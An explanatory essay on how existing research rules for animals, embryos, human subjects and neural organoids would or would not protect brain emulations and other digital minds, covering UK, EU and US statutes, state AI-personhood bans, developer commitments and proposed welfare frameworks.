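Scientists had a limit on human embryo research long before they could exceed it. In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the limit to a 1979 US government report that suggested allowing research on embryos until the 14th day. Congress never made the limit law, but American scientists still use it as a guide.

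In July 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on embryo research, which reported two years later, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*. The committee agreed that embryos deserved some protection, but most members wanted to permit research under licence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* explains that the committee chose the 14-day limit by considering when an embryo might feel pain and when it becomes a single definite individual. At about 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo was thought no longer able to split into twins.

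The committee wanted a rule that people who disagreed about embryos could live with, and did not claim that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on the 14th day. PET's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* points out that a number was easier to enforce than a stage of development. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but opponents delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. The 14-day limit became law in 1990, enforced by a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

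MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* says scientists were satisfied with the limit because it lay far beyond what they could do. The rule had hardly restricted research for 26 years when, in 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks. Calls to relax it grew once it began to restrict their work.

The HFEA has recommended doubling the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab to 28 days, and PET, a British fertility charity, welcomes the change. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) had already removed the 14-day limit from its list of prohibited work in 2021. According to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, Warnock thought that scientists could learn a great deal from a longer limit, but that extending it as soon as they could reach it would raise fears of a slippery slope.

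Britain has not yet changed its 14-day rule. In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still asking, in *Public dialogue* (2026), whether it was time to revisit it. The Netherlands loosened a different restriction in November. Dutch researchers could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, but Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that they may now create embryos purely for research. The Senate approved the new law, which keeps the 14-day limit, by 38 votes to 35. Opponents objected to creating human life in order to destroy it, which is also the obvious objection to making disposable copies of digital minds.

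So the limit has lasted ten years since it first restricted anybody, which is fairly impressive. Once a limit is law, whoever wants to change it has to win a vote, whereas before 1990 the people who wanted protection had to win one. However, the rule depends on embryos developing on a known timetable. Scientists can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilising an egg, and it is unclear what day 14 means for these structures. An emulation would have no such timetable, since a copy of an adult brain would be an adult from the moment someone started it.

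### Neural organoids

Neural organoids are small lumps of human brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to study development, disease and drugs. Scientists described the first widely used method for growing them in 2013. Organoids are the closest precedent for emulations because both raise the worry that a laboratory may make something that starts to feel without anyone noticing.

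In 2021, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, thought it very unlikely that existing brain organoids were conscious or could feel pain. It considered oversight adequate for the time being, but said this might change as organoids became more complex. For similar reasons, the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines of the same year exempted most organoid research from specialised review. Existing rules mainly protect the people who donate the cells and any animals that receive the tissue.

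By November 2025 some scientists and ethicists were calling for continuing international oversight. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, reported in 2026 that responsibility was spread across many organisations and that none could deal with every problem alone. The Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced a group of regulators, funders and researchers that will write best-practice guidance on consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for neural organoids. A laboratory could ignore this guidance without breaking the law.

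Progress has been slow despite publicity, though journalists had no victim to write about. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* found that 61 per cent of the press items it examined discussed artificial consciousness, more than any other ethical issue.

Meanwhile, organoids are becoming useful. In November 2026 the British government opened a £20 million laboratory in Cambridge that will test drugs on miniature organs, partly to replace animals. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Mini lab-grown human organs to boost search for new treatments* cites studies suggesting that organoids could cut drug companies' research costs by 10 to 26 per cent. The laboratory is not specifically for brain tissue, and most organoids raise no question of sentience. But companies that came to rely on brain organoids for savings of that size would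 have a reason to resist later restrictions on their use, and the same would be true of emulated mice.

### What prompted the rules

| Research subjects | Starting event | Time until a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, Britain | Norwich demonstration, 1874 | 2 years |
| Animals, United States | Reports on stolen and neglected dogs, 1965–66 | Under 1 year |
| Human subjects, United States | Press exposure of Tuskegee, 1972 | 2 years |
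| Embryos, Britain | First IVF birth, 1978 | 12 years |
| Neural organoids | First widely used method, 2013 | None specific to them after 13 years |

Legislatures acted quickly once a scandal broke, but a scandal can take a long time to break. At Tuskegee it took forty years. Only the limit on embryo research came before anyone had done what it was meant to prevent. Parliament set that limit without a scandal, after twelve years of committees and argument.

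Public anger forced lawmakers to regulate research on animals and human subjects, but it usually took an insider or an expert witness to provoke that anger: doctors in the Norwich audience, Klein in front of the commission, Buxtun in the Public Health Service. Scientists then strongly influenced the rules. The embryo rules succeeded largely because the 14-day limit reassured a worried public and didn't hinder researchers at the time. The debate over organoids has mostly involved scientists and ethicists, who have produced reports and guidelines.

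These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so we can't use them to estimate how likely protection is. People remember them partly because rules followed, or because the abuses were notorious. A fair count would also include research that never led to a law. For example, scientists have experimented on fruit flies for over a century, and neither the British nor the American Act protects them. The four cases also influenced one another, and they come mostly from two countries with a free press and elected legislatures.

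These cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. The 14-day limit on embryo research counts against the claim that lawmakers never act before the harm, and the Tuskegee syphilis study is evidence that being able to suffer and complain doesn't guarantee protection.

### What animals suggest about digital minds

Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, use attitudes to animals to work out how people might react to conscious AI. They point to psychological, social and economic influences, several of which Krawczyk summarises in *Weekly Psych Update*. People see more of a mind in a chimpanzee, with its expressive face, than in an ant. They sympathise with dogs more than pigs, though both are intelligent, because dogs are pets and pigs are livestock. People might likewise sympathise more with an AI companion than with an AI that does a job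 out of sight.

The pig is the more troubling case, because most people accept that pigs can suffer. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, doubts that animal consciousness was ever very controversial outside science. On this view, animals have mainly lacked protection that holds when somebody wants to use them. Pasternack (2022) reports that a Spanish company announced plans for the world's first octopus farm even though EU law already recognised animals as sentient. At the time, Britain was also about to create a committee to check whether government decisions took proper account of octopuses' welfare as sentient beings.

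Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes two ways in which using animals limits people's concern for them. Some people deny that an animal has much of a mind when admitting it would threaten a practice such as eating meat. Others accept that the animal feels but withhold concern anyway. Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022), in *Unpalatable truths*, found that people who were more committed to eating meat tended to stay ignorant of what food animals' minds are like. This is a correlation, and it may instead arise because people who know little about these animals find it easier to enjoy eating them.

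An experiment by Allen and Caviola comes closer to the situation in a laboratory. Participants could earn more money by harming an AI, which they did not think was sentient. On average, they harmed it in about 1.8 of three rounds. Caviola describes this as evidence of reluctance, and many participants did say that harming it was "just wrong", but they still took the money in most rounds. A researcher with a promising drug would have much more at stake than these participants did.

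The same pair of researchers asked people about a "digital human" described as having exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. Participants still credited it with only about half as much sentience. This is bad news for emulations, because researchers in a real laboratory would dispute that they have this capacity.

Acting early may help. The animal advocate Tobias Leenaert argues that it is easier to think clearly about beings and protect them in law before anyone depends on using them. He contrasts this with the attempt to free Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo. The judges refused partly because, they said, recognising her as a legal person would have consequences too vast for society to handle. The 14-day limit supports his argument, since it was adopted when it would disrupt little research. Organoids count somewhat against it, because lawmakers have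 had an early opportunity to regulate them and have so far passed few laws.

### Where the analogy with animals fails

In a dispute about sentience, defenders of an emulated mouse could argue that it copies an animal that scientists already accept feels pain. Nobody could make that argument for an octopus, whose brain is very different from ours or a rat's. The Ethics Blog describes a related thought experiment by Birch and Kristin Andrews, about a robot rat that behaves exactly like a real one and has its brain copied neuron for neuron. They argue that it would be inconsistent to accept certain signs of pain in the rat but reject them in the robot. The philosopher Kathinka Evers thinks the change from living tissue to silicon needs more attention than they give it.

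Sebo (2026) notes in *Everything and nothing is conscious* that scientists have historically assumed that animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise. He suggests that the opposite assumption is often better for both science and ethics. If regulators kept the old assumption for software, a laboratory could go on using copies of digital minds for as long as people disagreed about whether silicon systems can be conscious.

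An emulated person could also speak, and might have a name and a family. Dogs gained more protection than rats partly because voters could imagine their own dog in the laboratory. An emulated person's relatives would need much less imagination, because the emulation would be modelled on someone they knew. But the Victorians knew that a silent animal might still be in pain. Some physiologists used curare, a drug that paralyses an animal without dulling its pain, and it did not count as an anaesthetic under the 1876 Act. Disconnecting an emulation's voice and limbs would similarly hide any pain it felt.

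Emulations would be harder to protect than laboratory animals or embryos because they would be easier to copy and hide. Laboratory animals need cages, food and people to look after them, which limits their number and gives inspectors something to count. Embryo researchers depend on eggs and embryos that patients donate. A laboratory with an emulation file could make a thousand copies without a new supply of subjects, and there would be no cages for inspectors to count.

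The people who exposed past abuses also had access to evidence through journals, official records or medical classes. In 1881 Cobbe compared medical journals with Home Office records and accused a leading physiologist of experimenting on monkeys without the right licences, although the prosecution failed. In 1903 two women studying medicine in London published an account of repeated experiments on a brown terrier, which later led to riots. A company running copies of digital minds on rented computers might publish nothing and admit no students. Its computers could keep a complete record of every run, which would be far better evidence than any Victorian inspector had, but the company would decide whether to keep that record and who could read it.

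## What present law says about an emulated mind

Legislators wrote the rules on animal and human research with bodies in mind. Two hypothetical cases show how far those rules would apply to a brain emulation. In one, a laboratory records the activity of a living mouse's brain, kills the mouse, maps the brain and runs thousands of copies. In the other, a woman leaves her brain to science, and after her death a laboratory maps it and starts a copy that remembers her life. Neither kind of copy exists yet, so the answers have to come from the wording of the statutes.

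### The mouse

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and any living cephalopod. An animal counts as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. The Act therefore covers the real mouse while researchers record from its neurons. The Home Office controls such work through a triple licensing system, according to the University of Nottingham's *Animal Research at Nottingham*. Protection ends when the researchers destroy the mouse's brain to map it, before they start the first copy. The copies never had any circulation, so a court would have to interpret "living" very broadly to include them.

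Ministers can extend the Act by order, as they did for the octopus, but only to more kinds of invertebrate. The Act defines an invertebrate as any animal that is not a vertebrate. To protect an emulated mouse this way, a minister would have to argue that a computer program is an invertebrate animal, so in practice Parliament would need to change the law.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) covers "live non-human vertebrate animals" and live cephalopods. According to its preamble, cephalopods are included because there is scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. That reason would apply just as well to a sentient emulation. Courts sometimes interpret a law according to its purpose, but to apply the directive to an emulation, they would have to read both "live" and "animals" as covering it.

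The directive forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless the animal also gets adequate pain relief. Emulations fall outside the directive, so a laboratory that disconnected an emulated mouse's limbs would break no rule. But their exclusion also means that the directive's limit on stricter national rules should not stop a member state from protecting them. That limit lets member states keep stricter rules for the animals the directive covers only if those rules were in force in November 2010.

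American law fails to protect the emulated mouse for a different reason. The Animal Welfare Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture § 2132*, has applied to "live or dead" animals since 1970, so an animal's death does not exclude it. But the Act covers only dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and any other "warm-blooded animal" that the Secretary of Agriculture adds, and a program is not warm-blooded. It also excludes "mice of the genus Mus, bred for use in research", so even if a court accepted that an emulated laboratory mouse was a mouse, the Act would give it no more protection than the original had. A lawyer might have a slightly stronger case for an emulated beagle because the Act covers dead dogs, although a file made from a dead dog is not itself a dog.

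### The dead donor

If any existing rules covered the emulated woman, they would be those for human research. In the United States, these are the 1991 regulations known as the Common Rule. *Human Subject(s)*, a US Department of Energy glossary entry, defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Marshall University gives the same wording from the federal health department's regulations.

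Much of this definition would fit an emulation. Intervention includes manipulating a subject's environment for research, which a laboratory would do constantly to an emulated person, and interaction includes talking to her. The obstacle is again the word "living". The donor has died, and her copy, though perhaps an individual, is not alive in the ordinary biological sense. The agencies could amend the definition without waiting for Congress, because it is in a regulation.

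An ethics committee might still get involved to protect other people. If a researcher asked the copy about her marriage, she might reveal private information about her husband. He is alive, so he would arguably be a human subject whose privacy the committee would have to consider. If a future scanning method left the original alive, she would probably be a human subject too, because the experiments would produce private information about her. The committee would have no duty to ask how the copy felt about the questions.

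### Consent, data protection and the EU AI Act

Laws on tissue donation would give the donor some say before she died. In England, the Human Tissue Act 2004 generally requires consent before anyone can store or use a dead person's tissue for research. American state laws let adults leave their bodies to research. A brain bank could ask donors whether they would accept being emulated, and supply tissue only to laboratories that agreed to respect their answers.

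However, the British Act regulates material that contains human cells, and electron microscope images of a brain contain none. A donor who signed a general consent to "research" twenty years ago also probably did not consider that she might wake up as a copy. Even a well-drafted consent form would protect only the donor's wishes, and these laws provide no way to consider the copy's.

European data protection law covers information about an identifiable "natural person". It does not cover the dead, although member states may make their own rules about them. The donor's husband would keep his rights over whatever her file revealed about him. If the donor were still alive, she would have stronger rights, including the right to have her personal data erased, and therefore the copy deleted, subject to exceptions for research.

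The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. An emulation might well qualify. But the Act is meant to protect people from AI, and it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would not cover an emulation kept in a laboratory for that purpose. It might cover an emulation that a company sold as a product, but in order to protect customers from possible harm by the emulation.

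### A legal preference for computer models

European law also pushes laboratories towards computer models. The 2010 directive requires researchers to use a satisfactory method without live animals "wherever possible", and it forbids an animal experiment if EU legislation recognises a way to get the result without a live animal. If regulators recognised emulated mice as a valid way to test painkillers, using real mice for that test would become illegal in the EU, even for a laboratory that suspected the emulations could feel pain.

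The directive requires researchers choosing between animal experiments to prefer those that use the fewest animals, cause the least pain and involve the animals least able to feel it. But it doesn't require them to compare the suffering of an animal with that of whatever replaces it, so a method without live animals counts as painless however many emulations it uses. If a laboratory recorded from one live mouse and then ran a million emulations of it, the directive would require it to account for only the live mouse.

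The same preference is growing elsewhere. Congress found in 1985 that tests without animals could be faster, cheaper and more accurate for some purposes, according to notes published with the Animal Welfare Act on govinfo. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies (a class of protein drugs), and named computer models of toxicity among the replacements. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. Neither plan includes a test for whether a replacement could suffer.

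That omission does no harm at present. The software these regulators have in mind predicts things like whether a compound will damage the liver, and nobody suspects it of feeling anything. But an emulated mouse would also be a computer model that spares animals, so the same policies could encourage its use without anybody deciding that copies of a mouse's brain should be treated like such software.

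### American laws against AI personhood

None of these laws was written for digital minds, but several American states have considered laws that would deny artificial intelligence the legal personhood that companies have.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | In force since July 2022 |
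| Utah | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, land, weather and other nonhuman things | In force since May 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Would prohibit AI from having personhood | Proposed as House Bill 3546; position as of January 2026 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI nonsentient and stop it from owning property, marrying or managing a company | In a Senate committee in March 2026 |
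| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 for the 2027 session |

Washington and South Carolina are also among the states where similar measures have passed or been proposed, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Liebman writes that North Dakota considered a ban in 2023 but ended up with only a general definition of "person" for interpreting its statutes.

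The two laws in force had little to do with AI. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's, told a committee that the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. She said nobody in Idaho was trying to get personhood for nonhumans and called her bill "proactive". Her examples of trouble elsewhere were an orangutan that had arrived in Florida with legal rights and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to have workers' rights. Liebman, a law professor who supports wider personhood, calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed 50 to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate.

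Walt Brooks got the idea for his Utah bill to define personhood from a constituent, and at first laughed at it. He came to believe that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and cited a river in Brazil and Happy, the New York elephant. A supporter called the bill a "critical guardrail" for human uniqueness. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the Senate passed it 19–6 along party lines. A student told legislators about a survey in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake, but the House still voted 58–11 for the bill. This is one small reason not to expect favourable poll answers about digital minds to decide how legislators vote.

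The newer proposals are mostly about liability. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, wants to stop a company from blaming its AI for a self-driving car crash, or for what a chatbot said to a child who then came to harm. He said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Missouri, Mike Moon's bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*. Kentucky's Adrielle Camuel wants to make sure people stay responsible for crimes they commit with AI (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Moon and Maynard are Republicans, and Camuel is a Democrat (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*), so this approach has supporters in both parties.

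The worry about liability is reasonable. Some legal scholars have proposed making AI a legal person so that victims could hold it liable, but Liebman notes that this could protect its makers as a company protects its shareholders. A victim who sued a program with no money would get nothing. However, a legislature can make owners pay for the harm their AI causes without deciding anything else about its legal status. The liability debate also doesn't address harm done to an AI, which is the relevant issue for disposable copies.

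### Would an emulation count as artificial intelligence?

Neither Idaho's statute nor Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines artificial intelligence, although the Utah law defines "land" and "body of water". Someone defending an emulated donor could argue that her intelligence is natural because the laboratory copied it from a brain rather than designing it. Specialists in emulation draw much the same distinction. An opponent would reply that a mind running on a computer is artificial whatever its origin, and an ordinary reader would probably agree.

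Showing that she is not artificial intelligence would not help her much, because both laws also exclude inanimate objects, and a court could easily put a computer and its files in that category. Utah's last category covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Biologists use domains to classify living things, such as bacteria, and an emulation belongs to no domain.

She could try instead to prove that she was human. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Species are biological groups, and she would have human memories but no human body or cells. These laws would bar an emulated mouse either way, as a nonhuman animal if a court thought it was a mouse, and as AI or an inanimate object if not.

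*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, compares these laws with protections for embryos. Utah's stated policy gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people who have been born. Utah's lawmakers have so far chosen a test based on species. Under that test, an emulated adult who might have a lifetime of memories and beg for her life has a much weaker claim than an embryo, which has no memories and cannot yet feel anything.

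Idaho's drafting history is a reason not to read too much into the exact words. Nichols's first version denied personhood to "animals", which literally includes humans, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably includes companies. Within days she replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and exempted companies. Given these oversights, legislators were probably not thinking about brain emulations, so a court would have to guess what they would have wanted.

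### Protection without personhood

A state could protect an emulation without recognising it as a legal person. Dogs are not legal persons, but people who torture them can go to prison. Welfare laws place duties on people, so a state could forbid painful experiments on emulations and inspect laboratories without giving the emulations any rights.

Some Utah legislators who backed the bill made this point themselves. Norm Thurston said the state already had ways to make sure that animals "are treated humanely". Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights, as long as nobody called it a person.

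The wording of Utah's law makes Kennedy's idea harder than he suggested. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. A court could read this as the full set of rights and obligations, or as any right within it. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), a group that campaigns for animals' legal rights, favours the second, broader reading and says the law stops courts from recognising the rights or duties of certain nonhuman entities. It sued in January 2025 to have the law struck down. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it found that it could not rule on the dispute, so it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Even the broader reading would not affect duties placed on laboratories.

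An emulation would lose the chance to go to court. Idaho put its law in the part of its code on who can be a party to a civil case. An opponent of Utah's bill told senators that personhood lets an entity's interests be represented in court, as companies' already are. Chomanski's proposal that outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals would face this problem, unless the legislature let those outsiders sue in their own names. Otherwise an emulation would depend on a regulator or prosecutor to act for it, as laboratory animals mostly do.

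Utah's bar applies to the legislature as well as to courts and agencies, but a later legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute or write an exception to it. Until then, judges and regulators could not respond on their own to the first convincing emulation. Liebman argues that calling something a nonperson helps to justify violence against it. The label may affect attitudes in this way, but laboratories used mice in enormous numbers long before these laws existed, and the label does not explain why dogs get more protection than mice.

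Missouri's bill would be a bigger obstacle to a future welfare law than Idaho's or Utah's because it would declare AI nonsentient, and animals are usually protected because they can suffer. If a court treated emulations as AI, a company accused of cruelty to one could cite the statute to argue that the emulation felt nothing. The legislature could still pass a welfare law later, but supporters would first have to persuade it to retract its declaration that AI is nonsentient. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's definitions were unclear and would invite lawsuits against AI developers. Courts hearing such lawsuits might have to decide whether "AI" includes a copied brain.

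### What developers have promised

No law protects digital minds, so their only safeguards come from the companies that make them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was that the models might have morally relevant interests.

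This promise protects the file but not the individual copies. A language model runs as many separate conversations, each of which stops when the user leaves. A drug company could make the same promise about an emulated mouse, keep the original file archived for decades, and still delete 1,000 copies every afternoon. Even if deletion does a copy little harm while the file survives, the promise would not prevent any pain the copies felt while running.

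Another of Anthropic's measures does apply to single copies. In August 2025 the company let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. An emulated patient with a similar power could stop an experiment. But a laboratory would lose its data every time a copy quit a pain study, while a chatbot company loses almost nothing when a model ends a few abusive conversations.

Both measures apply to trained AI systems, and Anthropic can withdraw them at any time. Eon has talked about a rich environment for its simulated fly, which is the closest thing to a promise about an emulation, but no outsider can enforce it.

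## Proposals to allow research on emulations under rules

Under voluntary promises, each developer decides what it owes a copy. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed a standard for everyone, the "principle of assuming the most". He argued that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. A laboratory would then owe an emulated mouse or person whatever it owes a living one.

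Sandberg's main reason, given in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. If a laboratory wrongly assumes that an emulated mouse can feel, it wastes some effort, but if it wrongly assumes that the mouse can't, it may hurt thousands of copies before anyone finds out.

He also distrusts the people who would otherwise decide. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg writes that institutions find it easier to treat a simulation as no problem because that avoids work and conflict. Once people have decided that something doesn't matter morally, many have a motive to keep it that way. Under his principle, the laboratory would have to argue for an exemption.

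Another of Sandberg's arguments applies even if the emulation feels nothing. Kant thought animals did not matter in themselves, but that a person who kicks a dog is still cruel. Sandberg similarly argues that pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. The argument has little force against a drug company, because a technician who starts a batch of painkiller tests has no cruel impulse.

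### What the principle would require

The first consequence for an emulated mouse would be a limit on pain. A summary of one of Sandberg's talks, IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Below that limit, researchers would have to relieve any pain that was not necessary for the experiment. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. But the programmer would need to know which signals those were. Pain also affects sleep, appetite and learning, so removing it could spoil a study that was not about pain.

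Sandberg lists a monotonous environment among the possible harms. A richer virtual world would remedy this but require more computation. Mice are also social, and the obvious companion for an emulated mouse is another emulated mouse, whose welfare the laboratory would have to consider too.

Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", losing only their memories since the last backup. The principle would forbid deleting an emulated person against her will, but by itself it would not forbid deleting an emulated mouse, since laboratories may already kill mice painlessly.

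Caring for damaged early emulations could be the principle's most burdensome consequence. The first human scans may well be flawed, and if it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that researchers might end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them would save resources, but he leaves open whether researchers may store them while they try to make a better version. The principle also gives less guidance on damaged emulations than on others, because they no longer resemble their originals and may need care that no vet or doctor knows how to give.

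### Models that feel nothing

Taken literally, the principle would burden people whose models almost certainly feel nothing. A student running a crude model of a mouse brain would need the same approvals as a colleague experimenting on live mice, and some useful work on epilepsy or drug doses might never start.

Sandberg writes, however, that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence", and he told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would count as such evidence. Shiu's 2024 fly model would easily qualify for an exemption from being treated as a fly, since its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. Sandberg thought the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would probably also indicate a lack of consciousness, but he found that case more worrying.

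The duties also depend on which animal is copied. Laboratories are allowed to do almost anything to a fly or a worm, so treating an emulated fly like a real one takes hardly any effort, and the hobbyists of 2026 would have had little to change. The duties become demanding only for mammals, whose emulations are also more likely to feel something.

This reply mostly succeeds, but it carries over every mistake people make about the original animal. If flies do feel pain, the principle would permit someone to hurt a million emulated flies. The principle also gives little guidance on models that don't copy a particular brain. Sandberg worries about one such model, CyberChild, because its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism than some much larger models, even though each region had only 21 neurons.

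### Other frameworks

Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) proposes a procedure in place of Sandberg's single assumption. Experts first decide whether a being is a "sentience candidate", meaning that the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is good enough to design precautions. Panels of ordinary citizens then decide which precautions are proportionate. They ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks. The student's crude model would probably not be a candidate. A faithful mouse emulation probably would be, but a panel could give it less protection than a living mouse. Sandberg would not allow that without evidence against his assumption.

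Birch has no special rule for copying, but a panel could hardly judge whether an experiment was proportionate without asking how many copies the laboratory planned to run. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review his book and two others under the title *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, which points to a difficulty with weighing interests this way. If sentience gives a being moral standing, a large enough population of emulated mice might outweigh the human patients the research was meant to help. Limiting the number of copies in advance would avoid that conflict, which would be much harder to resolve once a million copies exist.

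*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily and publicly. An organisation should try to build conscious systems only if this would help prevent suffering or improve understanding of the risks. It should proceed in stages and consult outside experts. It should share its findings, but withhold information that would let irresponsible people create conscious systems and mistreat them. It should also avoid overconfident public claims about consciousness, a principle that much of Eon's publicity would have violated. Butlin and Lappas warn that developers could cause large numbers of conscious systems to suffer, but they set no limit on how many times anyone may run one.

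Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, address copying most directly. They want society to regulate how digital minds reproduce, because a profit-seeking firm may lack a parent's sympathy for what it creates. They also want it to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. By their standard, digital minds should spend nearly all of their time above the point where life feels neutral and never fall far below it. A pain study would break that rule. In a passage about computer characters created for entertainment, they allow that some limited harms might be justified where similar treatment of an animal would be. They expect fewer such exceptions for digital minds, since it may be easier to design one that does its job without suffering. That may hold for a trained AI system, but not for an emulation that has to respond to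 pain as the original did.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues in the summary of its *Ethics Framework* that people must answer questions about personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight before the technology matures. The summary does not mention limits on copying, although identity and moral status both bear on whether deleting a copy is wrong.

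### Rules that copying itself requires

Under existing rules for animal research, laboratories count the animals they use, but a copy of a digital mind can be reset to its saved state and used again. A laboratory could run a painful experiment ten thousand times on one copy and truthfully report one subject. A licence would therefore have to limit the total hours of experience at each level of pain, whether they came from many copies or from one copy reset repeatedly. The limit would have to apply to time as the copy experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a mind at double speed produces the same experience in half the time, so under a limit on computer time, a laboratory could cause twice as much pain by doubling the speed.

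The laboratory would also need a register of every start, pause, reset, transfer and deletion, with the purpose of each run and the saved state it came from. Transfers matter because anyone who received the file could make unlimited copies. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking.

Resetting needs its own limit because it removes the usual signs of overuse. A living animal may show visible harm after an experiment, and European rules restrict its reuse after severe pain. An emulated mouse that has been reset looks as healthy on its thousandth run as on its first. Runs after a reset should count towards the approved number, and a laboratory should have to explain why it needs to repeat a run it has already recorded.

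At the end of a run, somebody has to choose whether to delete the copy, store it or let it continue. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer developers of the most advanced AI systems to store the full state of every instance when it ends, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this. If a mouse emulation ran for an hour on four to seven GPUs, at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $12–21, leaving one or two cents for storage. That is far too little to keep a file that fills most of a hard disk.

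For such cases, Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing only the starting file, the random numbers and the inputs, which would take up very little space and let someone later work out the final state exactly. But anyone reviving a copy from a pain study would have to recompute the whole run, including the pain. Bostrom and Shulman accept Duplication, so on their view this would double the suffering. Storing only the parts of the brain model that had changed since the starting file would avoid the problem, and an hour-old copy should have few of them.

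### What an original can agree to

If a person signs a consent form before a laboratory maps her brain, the scope of her consent depends on whether the copy is still her or a new person. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can amount to survival, like waking from a coma. If so, she has given ordinary consent to research and can withdraw it after she wakes as a copy. If the copy is a new person, the original is more like a parent enrolling a child in a study, and ethics committees generally let parents accept only small risks when the child has nothing to gain. On either view, the original cannot oblige the copy to stay in a painful experiment.

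The person being emulated can decide whether anyone may copy her, for which kinds of research, how many times, and what must happen to the copies afterwards. Her consent form should therefore set limits on the laboratory, and each copy should be free to refuse things she allowed.

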